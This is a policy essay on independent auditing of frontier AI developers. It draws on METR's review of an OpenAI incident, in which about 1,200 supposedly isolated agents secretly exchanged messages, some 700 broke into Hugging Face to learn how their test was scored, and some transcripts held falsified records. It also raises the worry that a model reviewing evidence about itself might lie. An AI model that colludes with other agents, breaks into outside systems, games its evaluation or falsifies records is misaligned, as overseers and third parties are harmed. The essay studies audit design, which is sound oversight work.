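| Who is admitted | Six METR employees | Teams from four organisations; OpenAI approves individual members in many cases |
| Scope | Models, incidents, safety practices and risk management | A separate agreed topic for each organisation |
| Talking to staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information as they would with colleagues | Apollo and Transluce have lists of approved staff |
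| Redaction | Limited categories, including customer data, legally privileged material and some details of model design | Confidential information |
| Delay | None reported | OpenAI can request one |
| Right to publish | No prior approval needed; METR can explain redactions and say whether it agrees with them | Assessors publish independently, subject to redactions and delays; Apollo can explain the limits on its work |

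METR's terms at Anthropic are clearly better for an auditor than its terms at OpenAI. *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (Mother Jones, 2026) reports that METR's assessment at OpenAI will be narrower than the one METR had proposed. Mother Jones isn't a neutral critic, because its publisher is suing OpenAI. In *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (NPR for Boise State Public Radio, 2026), Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale says that none of the four assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) argues that the company deserves credit for voluntarily choosing good partners but hasn't kept Altman's promise of "employee-like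 access".

One advantage of OpenAI's plan is that its four organisations use different methods, so they are less likely to share a blind spot than six people from one organisation.

Better terms of access wouldn't fix another weakness in Anthropic's arrangement, which is that METR has only the access Anthropic gives it. Anthropic compares the arrangement to banking, where regulators place permanent inspectors inside the largest banks, but those inspectors have legal powers. A month before the terms came out, Gyges (2026) wrote in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR had too few staff for the job and that Anthropic could revoke any authority it had. The terms didn't solve the problem of authority. A contract could at least set a minimum period for the arrangement and require Anthropic to give public reasons for ending it early.

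### Testing

The auditor has to divide limited time between rerunning the developer's tests, trying new ones and reading records. METR had little choice in the Hugging Face case because OpenAI had shut down and encrypted the main model after the incident, and said that its own researchers couldn't use it either. METR therefore couldn't rerun any part of the episode to see what would make the agents behave differently.

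There was also far too much to read. Many transcripts were millions of tokens long (tokens are the word fragments that language models process). METR gave most of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, and they produced more than a thousand pages of analysis. One missed a large amount of data while preparing a chart. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. A third described an agent's malicious act without making clear that the act was deceptive.

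Worse, about 5% of the agents involved in the incident were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, so METR was relying on the model to help analyse evidence about its own behaviour. METR noticed no case of the model lying in its analysis but wasn't confident that it would have caught one. It would have been useful to have a model from another company read the transcripts too. OpenAI was unlikely to send its secret transcripts to a competitor, but it could have let METR run an open-weight model on OpenAI's own machines.

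METR checked some of the machine work against better evidence. For example, the transcripts lacked exact times for individual actions, so METR's agents estimated them. METR compared 20 of these estimates with OpenAI's records and found them accurate to within a few minutes.

Auditors will increasingly need AI models to help them review records, because nobody can read a million pages in a week. They should still be able to trace every important conclusion back to records that a person has read, because otherwise they are presenting a model's opinion as their own.

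### Interviews and the OpenAI dismissals

Staff can tell an auditor which records to ask for and which rules people ignore. METR spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers and described them as forthcoming. Its main technical contact was Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher. About five weeks after METR published its report, OpenAI fired him and two colleagues, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang.

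Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him, without giving details or putting anything in writing, that it had fired him because of how he had communicated with METR. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added, in a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believed the real reason was his warnings that people were losing the ability to monitor AI agents' reasoning. Balesni said the company had accused him of talking too much to outside safety organisations and implied that he had leaked its intellectual property, which he denied. In a joint letter, the three researchers warned that the dismissals had made their former colleagues afraid to speak.

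OpenAI denied that the dismissals had anything to do with safety concerns or speaking out. It said an investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* that the company also said the misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside organisation. OpenAI said it agreed with the letter's recommendations and was still committed to bringing in outside evaluators, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

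OpenAI hasn't published its evidence, so outsiders can't tell which account is right. The effect on an auditor may be much the same either way. An employee who sees an auditor's main contact lose his job, and doesn't know exactly what he did wrong, will probably say less to the next auditor. That auditor may then hear no complaints and wrongly conclude that there are no problems.

The terms OpenAI announced in November could make this worse. If an employee who is not on the approved list approaches Apollo's team, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list, and those who are on it may feel safer as a result. But an employee who is worried about their manager is unlikely to go through the company first, so assessors may hear mostly from people the company chose.

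A better contract would list what staff may not share and let them discuss everything else. It would let auditors interview people privately, including former employees, without the developer enforcing confidentiality agreements against them. If the developer dismisses someone who spoke to an auditor within, say, a year of the audit, the contract could require it to show its evidence to an independent arbitrator. A complete ban on such dismissals wouldn't work, because it would also protect people who really had leaked secrets. The auditor's report should also disclose how many of the auditor's contacts the developer dismissed or moved during the audit.

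### Findings and the developer's reply

METR found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Roughly 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. The attack seemed aimed more at learning how OpenAI was scoring their test than at stealing the answers. At least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, contained records the agents had falsified, although every case METR found was a small trial.

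METR separated its own observations from what OpenAI had told it. For example, it said that OpenAI had described the transcripts as unredacted, and added that it had seen no sign of redaction. If a report mixes the two, readers can mistake a developer's claim for an auditor's finding.

The developer should then be able to correct mistakes, since even a good auditor can misread an unfamiliar system. OpenAI received METR's first full draft on 1 August and commented on several later versions. This improved the report. After METR warned in its second report that its transcripts covered only a minority of the activity, OpenAI provided the much larger set.

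OpenAI's comments led METR to change the report's structure, emphasis and tone. METR admits that its worry about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders again affected its judgement calls during editing and redaction, but it stands by its substantive conclusions. Readers can't judge how much the tone changed, because METR published only the final version.

METR (2026) was more open when it reviewed Anthropic's argument about the risk of its models automating research and development. Anthropic planned changes to its risk report in response, and METR published both its original review and an updated one, with an appendix on the differences. The evidence for METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* included five passages missing from the public version of Anthropic's report and answers to more than two dozen questions. Auditors won't always be able to publish a first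 draft, because it may contain secrets or unfair mistakes. They could still publish a list of the conclusions that changed after the developer's reply, with the evidence for each change. If a conclusion became milder and the auditor can't point to any new evidence, the developer probably persuaded the auditor to soften it.

### Publication

Some information has to be kept out of a published report, so the auditor and developer have to agree on what the developer can remove and what readers will be told about the removals. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from METR's report apart from the general scope and terms. METR's private version quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public one, citing intellectual property. METR paraphrased some of the others.

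OpenAI had an interest in the wording because lawsuits were likely (California has since filed one). METR's main protection was a statement on the first page that OpenAI had removed nothing important to the report's conclusions, except where noted. If METR had disagreed with an important redaction and OpenAI had refused to let it describe what was missing, METR could have changed the statement to warn readers.

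Every audit report should carry a similar statement. Its absence is a bad sign, because readers can't tell a complete report from one with its worst finding removed. Brundage and colleagues would also give the unredacted report to the company's board. This would stop executives from hiding a finding from the people who can dismiss them, though it wouldn't help customers or the public.

A contract should also set a maximum delay for publishing the audit report. A developer may reasonably want a few weeks to fix a security hole before criminals read about it. But if it can delay the report until after a model's release, customers will start using the model without knowing what the auditor found. The report should also give the date on which the auditor finished it.

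### Follow-up

Someone has to check whether the developer fixed the problems, and how often they should check depends on what the auditor examined. Brundage and colleagues suggest reviewing governance and safety culture once or twice a year, while a new release or serious incident would trigger a separate review. Software would monitor faster changes, such as a new tool or a looser filter.

METR's agreement with OpenAI did not cover the company's planned fixes, and METR didn't see OpenAI's own report on the incident before both reports came out on the same day. METR therefore couldn't confirm that OpenAI had closed the gaps that let the agents communicate. Embedded assessors can check this more easily because they are still on site when the developer says the fixes are finished.

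The auditor and developer should agree before the audit starts on who will check the fixes and by when. They should also agree that the auditor can publish the result even if the developer has done nothing. Otherwise the developer can accept every recommendation in public and quietly drop the expensive ones.

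## Getting developers to join and keep to the rules

A developer can avoid bad findings by never joining a voluntary scheme, or by leaving after its first critical audit. Strict rules may therefore keep away the developers that most need checking, but if the rules are so easy that every developer joins, passing an audit proves little.

Delaying a release can cost a developer far more than the auditor's fee, which is rarely what puts developers off. Brundage and colleagues put a moderately thorough audit at $1 million or more, a small sum for a frontier developer. Suppose a new model would earn $20 million a day and a strict auditor persuades its developer to hold it back for six weeks. The developer loses $840 million in sales, and a rival outside the scheme can use those weeks to win its customers.

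### Who gains from a shared label

A shared label helps a company most when its own reputation is weak. Suppose customers would pay $100 for a careful developer's service and $60 for a careless one's. Both developers join a scheme with easy rules, and customers begin to rely on the label instead of looking up each company's record. They now pay $80 for either service. The careless developer gains $20 and the careful one loses $20, which gives the careful developer a reason to leave and rely on its own reputation. If it does, customers will soon see the label as a sign of a careless company.

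Strict rules can reverse this, because they cost a careless developer more than a careful one. Suppose customers can't tell the two developers apart and pay each $80. Meeting a strict standard costs the careful developer $5 per customer, since it already does most of what the standard requires, and the careless one $50. The careful developer joins, charges $100 and keeps $95. The careless one would keep only $50 if it joined, so it stays out and charges $60.

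Customers can now trust the label, but the careless developer is still in business, and its model can still harm people who never bought it. To bring it in, someone has to make staying out less profitable. If customers would pay only $40 for a service without the label, the careless developer would earn more by meeting the standard and joining.

### Responsible Care

The American chemical industry tried a scheme with easy rules. In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and badly damaged the industry's reputation. In 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association launched a programme called Responsible Care and made it a condition of membership. Members promised to follow codes on pollution, plant safety, transport and other matters. They reported on their own progress, outsiders did not check the reports, and the association did not expel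 members that fell behind.

In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), Andrew King and Michael Lenox studied the results by following about 3,600 plants, owned by some 1,500 companies, from 1987 to 1996. American plants must report their toxic chemical releases to the government, so the researchers could weight each release by its toxicity and compare plants of similar size in the same line of business. Companies that polluted more than their peers were more likely to belong to the programme. Plants across the industry became cleaner over the period, but members' plants improved more slowly than non-members'.

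Joining wasn't necessarily a sign of bad faith, since large, well-known polluters also faced the most public pressure to join such a programme. But when Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger later adjusted for companies' choice to join, in *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (2013), they still estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16% compared with similar plants outside the programme.

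The same two researchers found a very different result for accidents, which membership cut by about three per 100 plants each year, or nearly 70%. A plausible explanation is that an explosion kills a company's own workers and stops its production, while pollution mostly harms the neighbours. If developers behave the same way, a lax AI scheme might help somewhat to prevent the theft of models, which hurts the developer, but do much less to prevent harm to strangers.

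The threat of expulsion seems to change who joins. Lenox and Jennifer Nash compared four trade association programmes in 2003 and found that Responsible Care attracted the dirtier companies in the chemical industry. The forest products industry's programme, which did expel members for breaking its rules, did not attract the dirtier companies in its industry. The chemical association eventually toughened its programme, and in the mid-2000s began to require outside certification of members' management systems.

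### The nuclear operators' institute

American nuclear operators built a much stricter scheme. In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down, and by the end of the year the industry had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, or INPO. Every company that runs a commercial reactor in the United States belongs to it. About every two years, a team of INPO staff and engineers from other operators spends roughly two weeks at each plant, watches people work and grades the plant from 1 to 5. INPO shows the grades to the chief executives of the other operators at a private annual meeting, but not to the public.

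Joseph Rees called his book about INPO *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) because a serious accident at one plant could turn the public against all of them. The operators are also tied together financially, so one that tolerates another's carelessness may end up paying for it. If an accident uses up one operator's liability insurance, federal law makes all of them contribute, with a cap of more than $150 million for each reactor they own. They also jointly own an insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which expects its customers to belong to INPO and considers INPO's grades when it sets premiums.

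The average American reactor had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns in 1980 and about one a year by the mid-1990s. It's hard to say how much of this drop INPO caused, because every operator joined and there were no non-members to compare them with. The federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, and operators earn more from a reactor that keeps running.

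The experience of Peach Bottom, a plant in Pennsylvania, suggests that INPO needed the regulator, the NRC. INPO had privately criticised the plant's managers for years without much effect. In March 1987 the NRC shut the plant after learning that its operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO's president then wrote a scathing letter to the company's leadership, and its two top executives soon left. INPO and the NRC can also both miss a serious fault, as their inspectors did at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where workers found in 2002 that acid had eaten a deep hole in the steel lid of the reactor vessel.

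AI developers would find it hard to inspect one another. In the 1980s most electricity companies had local monopolies and could usually pass their costs on to customers, so a visiting engineer from another operator posed little commercial threat. OpenAI would not let a Google engineer read its training code for two weeks. Independent auditors would have to inspect the developers instead, but the chief executives could still meet once a year to compare grades. That might embarrass a developer with a low grade more than bad press would, because the other chief executives would understand exactly what it had neglected.

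### The White House accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence has much weaker backing than INPO. President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX, signed it on 29 September 2026. Mark Zuckerberg proposed it and circulated the draft, according to Semafor and Politico reporting described in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026). Zuckerberg had opposed giving any outside body power over AI companies, and the accord does not do so. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended the lunch where the others agreed to it, but their companies did not sign.

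The accord has four layers:

- Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during training and in use. They cover cyber, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into other systems.
- An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
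- An independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The accord sets no penalties for signatories who break it and assigns no federal agency to supervise them. The National Law Review points out that it also doesn't name auditors, set qualifications for them or require anyone to publish their reports. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, warns that two developers could keep the same promise with audits of very different rigour. Her firm sells AI assurance and would benefit from stricter rules, but the accord's text does allow this. A year-long review by a large team and a fortnight's work by a paid consultant would both count as external audits.

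The accord was also easy to sign because the companies were already doing, or had promised to do, some of what it asks, according to AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*. That may be why companies with views on regulation as different as Anthropic's and Meta's signed it.

It originally had no timetable. On 3 December the signatories met the administration's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, and agreed on some dates, which Reuters reported from a White House statement:

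| Deadline | What each company agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form the internal team; hire an external auditor; announce how and when it will introduce the internal controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for the controls in place; aim to have the board committee meet to review compliance |

The companies promised only to "aim" for the board meeting. They also did not agree on a date by which the auditors must finish, as Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. A developer could sign a contract on 31 December for an audit due in 2029 and still meet the deadline. The auditors will also arrive a month before the developers need to have any minimum standards for them to check, which is an odd order.

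OpenAI appears to be the only signatory that has publicly linked named assessors to the accord. According to ITPro, it said in November that its agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire support its commitments. Anthropic already has a METR team on site and has also chosen Accenture. Either arrangement would probably satisfy the accord's loosely worded promise. Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX had apparently not announced an auditor for the accord by the first week of December.

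OpenAI's four assessors don't cover everything in the accord. Their topics mostly concern whether models behave as intended and whether monitoring would catch them if they didn't, while the accord also lists biological and chemical threats. Mowshowitz still finds it plausible that the arrangement satisfies the accord. If so, OpenAI can keep its promise to the president by doing less than Sam Altman publicly offered 17 days before the signing.

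Compared with the two older schemes, the accord looks more like Responsible Care in its early years than like INPO:

| | Responsible Care, early years | INPO | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who checks a member | The member itself | INPO staff and engineers from other operators | An internal team and an auditor that the company hires |
| Who must see the results | The association | Chief executives of the other operators | The company's own board committee |
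| What a bad result costs | Very little | Pressure from peers, possibly higher premiums | Nothing specified |
| Who can step in | Environmental regulators, but not to enforce the codes | The NRC, which can shut a plant | No designated agency |
| Do members compete? | Yes | Not much in the early years | Intensely |

The accord improves on early Responsible Care by bringing in an outside auditor, and it could become stricter. Its text says that turning the four layers into law over time may make sense, and Zuckerberg called the accord a start. The Super Intelligence Force must report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days of its creation on 4 October, according to Crowell & Moring. That makes the report due around 1 February 2027, the day after the last agreed deadline. If the report listed which companies had hired an auditor, whom they had hired and what the auditor could examine,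 the accord would be much harder to ignore.

The government can also hurt a developer, as it did when it froze Anthropic's models in June, but that power has no connection to audits. The NRC's power to shut plants helped INPO because operators knew that ignoring an inspector's warning might lead to a shutdown. AI developers have no particular reason to think that following or ignoring an auditor's recommendations would affect their chance of receiving an export-control order.

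### How well developers kept earlier promises

These companies have made voluntary promises before. Seven developers made eight commitments to the White House in July 2023, including outside testing, public reporting and protecting the weights of unreleased models. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Jennifer Wang and colleagues scored all 16 against a detailed rubric, using what each company had made public.

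OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average was only a little over half. The companies did worst on securing model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero. The researchers could only score public evidence, and companies have good reasons not to describe their defences in detail, so a company that scored zero may still have protected its weights. But outsiders could not tell whether most of the companies had kept this promise. An audit should solve this problem, because an auditor could inspect the defences in private and publish only whether they met a stated level.

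At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks by the next summit, in February 2025. They agreed to define what level of risk would be intolerable and to hold back any model they could not keep below it. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling et al., 2025) later assessed the 12 frameworks that companies had published against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%, and even a framework that combined the best parts of all 12 would have scored only 52%. The frameworks generally set no numerical limit on acceptable risk and did not specify which model abilities would make the company pause development.

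Because the companies had never promised to meet those 65 criteria, a low score shows how little a company could do while arguably keeping its word. xAI, for example, published a draft by the February deadline and promised a final version within three months, but did not publish it until August.

Vague wording also lets companies deny that they have broken a commitment. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in March 2025 and published the model's first safety document about three weeks later. Sixty British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google had described the March release as experimental, and said that it was keeping its public promises. An auditor would need a definition of "release" to settle the matter. A better commitment would read: "We will publish the test results before anyone outside the company can use the model."

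### Buyers

Large customers have the clearest way to punish a developer for refusing an audit, because they can buy from somebody else. Cloud computing companies accepted standard assurance reports largely because business customers kept asking for them. Some AI buyers already make similar demands. Microsoft requires certain suppliers of AI systems to hold certificates under ISO/IEC 42001, the management standard. Microsoft and Amazon also sell other developers' models through their cloud services, so they could ask for an audit report before listing a new model, even though neither signed the accord. But both have invested in developers whose models they sell, which gives them a reason to be lenient.

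A single buyer has little power over a frontier developer. A bank that spends $5 million a year on a model can ask for an audit, but a developer with billions of dollars in revenue can refuse and wait for the bank to give in. If 200 such banks asked for the same audit, the request would have $1 billion a year in spending behind it. The banks need to agree on what to ask for, because a developer that receives 200 different questionnaires will answer them all with marketing material.

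Buyers also care mainly about the product they use, so they may overlook models like the main one in the Hugging Face break-in, which OpenAI did not plan to sell. A purchasing contract can solve this by requiring a company-wide audit of the developer that includes models only its staff use. Buyers have their own reason to want this, since an escaped research model could attack them as easily as anyone else.

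Governments are large buyers too, and they can consider harm to the public as well as to themselves. But a government that depends on one developer's model for military or intelligence work may be as reluctant as the bank to stop buying it.

### Insurers

An insurer can charge developers more if they refuse an audit. The most developed attempt at this so far is AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company. The company and the AICPA, the American accountants' professional body, now offer AIUC-1 certification together with a SOC 2 examination, a widely used check of a company's security controls. Desai reports that the joint offering includes quarterly retesting. A firm that sells a customer-service agent might agree to certification and retesting to win a nervous client and get affordable insurance.

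AIUC-1 puts more pressure on companies that sell agents than on those that train frontier models. A seller can pass it without knowing how the developer tested the underlying model or what unreleased models the developer is running. Sellers could demand evidence from the developer, but most of them are small customers.

Frontier developers are also hard to insure. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had arranged cover of up to $300 million for new AI risks, though one person familiar with the policy said the true figure was much lower. Even $300 million would cover little of a disaster costing tens of billions of dollars. A developer that would bear most of the loss itself won't change its plans to save a few million dollars in premiums.

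A stronger arrangement, modelled on the nuclear industry, would make developers cover part of one another's losses. Each would then want to know how carefully the others worked. Suppose six developers agreed to share equally any loss between $1 billion and $13 billion. A disaster at one of them could cost each of the others $2 billion, so they would have good reason to insist on strict audits and to expel a company that failed them. Careful developers would probably refuse to join such a pool voluntarily, because they would expect to pay for the careless ones. In the nuclear industry, federal law made operators share the liability.

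### Investors, staff and publicity

Investors could make an audit a condition of new funding, and some may want one, since a disaster could wipe out their investment. But they also profit when a developer gets to market first. At the listed companies Alphabet and Meta, a shareholder resolution calling for independent audits would fail if the founders opposed it. Google's founders hold just over half of Alphabet's votes, and Mark Zuckerberg controls about 60% of Meta's.

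Skilled staff are scarce, so a developer has to take seriously their threats to leave. Staff don't always use that power to support outside checks. In November 2023 OpenAI's board, which had a duty to put the company's mission ahead of profit, dismissed Sam Altman. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to resign, and he returned within five days. Staff had many reasons to want him back, but they also stood to lose money, because the company was arranging for them to sell shares at a valuation of about $86 billion.

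Combined pressure from staff and publicity worked better on a smaller issue in May 2024. The news site Vox reported that OpenAI's exit agreements could cost former employees their vested shares if they criticised the company. OpenAI released most of them from the restriction within about a week. The demand was easy to meet, and every former employee could check whether OpenAI had met it. An audit, by contrast, may delay a profitable model, and few people can judge the audit's quality.

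Publicity is good at getting developers to make promises but less good at getting them to keep those promises. Altman promised embedded assessors soon after Anthropic did, while OpenAI was facing criticism over its agents' break-ins. NPR reported that OpenAI's terms two months later appeared much more restrictive than Altman's offer, but by then the story was about the details of access, which few newspaper readers will follow. A standards body could help by publishing a one-page comparison, updated monthly, of what each developer promised and what it has delivered. Reporters would then have a simple story to write each time a company missed a date.

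### When breaking a promise is illegal

A voluntary promise can become legally enforceable once a company uses it to win customers. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive business practices. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to their decisions. For example, no law requires a company to have its privacy practices certified, but a company that falsely claims to be certified is deceiving people.

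The FTC has enforced voluntary schemes in this way for years. Under two successive agreements between the United States and the European Union, American companies could choose to follow a set of privacy principles and say so publicly. The FTC brought dozens of cases against companies that falsely claimed to take part. It also acted against a certifier, TRUSTe, which told the public it rechecked every certified website each year. The FTC found that TRUSTe had failed to do so more than 1,000 times between 2006 and 2013. TRUSTe agreed to pay $200,000.

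The penalties usually come late. ABC News' *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) notes that FTC investigations can lead to civil penalties. However, the agency generally can't fine a company for a first deceptive statement unless the company has also broken a specific rule or order. It typically gets a settlement that bans the practice, often for 20 years, and can seek heavy fines if the company breaks it. Facebook settled over broken privacy promises in 2011 and paid $5 billion in 2019 for violating that settlement. Between those dates, an outside assessor, PwC, checked Facebook's privacy programme and reported that the controls were working during a period when Facebook already knew that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had improperly obtained users' data.

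The FTC has been investigating AI companies since the summer of 2026 and confirmed this publicly on 30 September, the day after the accord. *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks* (Keith, 2026) reports that the investigation also covers other AI companies. On 14 October the agency sent OpenAI and Anthropic legal demands for documents. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* reports that a spokesperson confirmed the demands concern possible violations of consumer protection law.

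Most of what is known about the scope comes from one unnamed person who spoke to Axios for Curi's *Scoop: The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (2026). Each demand runs to more than 50 pages and covers documents about security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies. The agency also plans to question executives under oath and to send demands to other AI organisations later. The request for marketing material matters most here, because it would let investigators compare what the companies told customers about safety with the companies' own records. The FTC has not announced any violations, and there is no public sign that it is checking compliance with the accord, whose first deadlines are still to come.

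The accord's wording would make such a case difficult, because an FTC lawyer would struggle to prove that a company's controls were not "robust". Proving that a company had falsely told customers it had hired an external auditor by 31 December would be much easier. The statement would also have to matter to customers, so a promise made only to the president is weaker evidence than the same promise on a sales page.

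Politics may also affect whether the FTC acts. Its chair, Andrew Ferguson, is a vice chair of the Super Intelligence Force and attended the meeting that set the accord's dates. He knows what the companies promised, but a case against a signatory would embarrass the administration that announced the accord. State attorneys general can also sue. On the day the FTC sent its demands, a group of them sued OpenAI under consumer protection laws for allegedly misleading users about the safety of its chatbot.

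A scheme can make enforcement easier through its membership agreement, which should require each developer to publish a dated statement to customers naming its auditor, the edition of the standard, the models covered and the date of the next report. A developer that leaves the scheme should have to remove the label and tell customers within, say, ten days. Developers would remain free to join or leave, but if one kept using the label after dropping the audits, the FTC or a state attorney general could point to a specific false statement in court.

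## Deciding what legal protection an audit earns

Legislatures can punish companies that lie about their audits, and they can reward companies that have real ones by letting an audit count in a company's favour when it is sued. A frontier developer could face claims worth billions of dollars if its model helped someone attack a hospital, so even partial protection might be worth far more than the auditor's fee. But when a developer escapes liability, the people its model harmed usually bear the loss, and legislators have disagreed about how much liability an audit should remove.

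### Five possible effects

Suppose a criminal uses a chatbot to break into a hospital's computers, a patient dies, and the family sues the developer for negligence. The family normally has to prove that the developer failed to take reasonable care and that this failure contributed to the death. If the developer passed an outside audit a month before the attack, the law could treat that audit in any of five ways. Successive versions of California's SB 813 used four of them.

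| Legal effect of the audit | What happens in the family's lawsuit | Version of SB 813 |
|---|---|---|
| Immunity | The family can't recover anything from the developer for the kinds of harm covered | None, though critics thought the March 2025 text came close |
| Affirmative defence | The developer wins if it proves that it met the law's conditions, such as holding a certificate, even if it was careless | March 2025 |
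| Rebuttable presumption of reasonable care | The court assumes that the developer was careful until the family produces evidence that it wasn't | May 2025 |
| Relevant evidence | The judge or jury weighs the audit along with everything else | Enacted law, September 2026 |
| None | The statute gives the audit no special status, and the ordinary rules of evidence apply | January and June 2026 |

The conditions attached to a legal protection matter as much as its label. An affirmative defence that requires only a valid certificate protects a developer almost as well as immunity. The defence is much weaker if the developer must also prove that it was still following the standard on the day of an attack, because a victim's family can then dispute what the developer did after the audit.

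A presumption of reasonable care also adds little to what the family must prove in a negligence case. They already have to prove carelessness, and any credible evidence of it would overcome the presumption. The presumption might help the developer get a weak case dismissed before trial. It would help less against a claim that the model was a defective product, because a company can be liable for a defect however careful it was.

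### Regulatory markets and Ball's safe harbour

The idea of having licensed private bodies check AI companies is older than the proposal to reward companies with legal protection. Jack Clark and Gillian Hadfield set it out in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020). In their model, a government decides the outcomes it wants and licenses several private regulators, which may be companies or non-profits. AI companies then buy supervision from a regulator of their choice. The regulators can compete on price and methods, but the government holds them all to the same public goals.

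For example, a government might limit how often chatbots give dangerous medical advice. One regulator could send inspectors to its clients, and another could monitor its own clients with software. A regulator whose clients kept exceeding the limit would lose its licence.

Companies in this model must buy supervision from a private regulator, so the government doesn't need to offer them legal protection as an incentive. Clark and Hadfield concede in a later paper, *Regulatory Markets* (2023), that such markets won't work in all circumstances. Catastrophic risks from frontier AI may be one of the harder cases, because a government can judge a private regulator by counting bad medical answers but not by its record on disasters that have not happened yet.

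*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) keeps the competing private regulators but makes joining voluntary. To encourage developers to join, it offers them protection from tort suits, in which people claim compensation for injuries or losses. Dean Ball was then a fellow at Fathom, which sponsored SB 813.

Under Ball's plan, a government body licenses private organisations that are independent of the industry. A developer that wants protection picks one and shows that it meets a heightened standard of care, and the organisation audits it about once a year. While the developer is certified, people harmed by a customer's misuse of its model can sue the customer for damages, but not the developer. The developer loses this protection if it was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. If the government revokes an organisation's licence, every developer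 that organisation certified loses protection too.

In the hospital example, a certified developer would probably be protected from the family's lawsuit, because a criminal misused its model. But the plan wouldn't have protected OpenAI after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. No customer was involved, and Ball wants developers to remain liable when their own models escape and cause harm.

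Ball prefers private regulators partly because he thinks that government agencies adopt new technology slowly and that Congress underfunds them. His example is the federal office that enforces export controls on AI chips. The office has broad bipartisan support but lacks money and modern computer systems. He also worries that a single AI regulator would attract lobbying from every profession that AI threatens, including doctors and lawyers, who might persuade it to make AI products less useful.

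Those arguments support private regulators, not legal protection. Ball argues for protection by comparing developers to telephone companies, which fraud victims can't sue just because the fraudster used a phone. The comparison works for a model that tidies up the grammar of a fraudster's emails, but it is much weaker for one that plans the fraud and finds the victims. Ball partly accepts this, since he also writes that police couldn't cope with 10,000 AI-assisted frauds a day if developers had little duty to prevent them. He expects the private regulators to impose that duty, so his case for protection depends on how strict they are.

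### How SB 813 changed

SB 813 was introduced in February 2025 as an unrelated bill on occupational therapists' records, according to its legislative history. On 26 March, Senator Jerry McNerney replaced the whole text with a plan close to Ball's. Under this plan, the state's attorney general would designate private "multistakeholder regulatory organizations", an early name for IVOs, to certify AI models and applications.

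Ball's plan covered only claims over misuse by customers, but the new text would make certification an affirmative defence against any claim for personal injury or property damage, except in cases of intentional misconduct. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), an analysis for its hearing on 29 April, called the new protection "near total immunity" and pointed out that it covered anyone who used a certified application as well as its developer.

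In its analysis, the committee gave the example of a company that buys certified driving software, notices serious safety problems and puts its cars on the road anyway. If a car killed a pedestrian, the family couldn't recover damages from either the company or the developer. The committee also thought that certified companies would have little reason to do more than the certificate required, and that certifiers would lower their standards to attract clients. It noted that Fathom, the bill's sponsor, hoped to become a certifier and believed only a handful of organisations could qualify.

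Three advocacy groups, including the Children's Advocacy Institute, objected that the defence would apply even if an armed AI drone accidentally brought down a passenger plane. A developer could keep its protection while the attorney general was trying to remove its certifier. The Consumer Attorneys of California, whose members represent people suing companies, argued that the protection was unnecessary because a developer could already tell a court that it had met a good standard. The group added that victims shouldn't lose their rights because a certifier had set a bad one.

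The driving and drone examples are strong objections to the bill but weaker ones to Ball's plan, which covers neither self-driving cars nor drones. His plan would also leave companies that deploy AI liable for their own carelessness.

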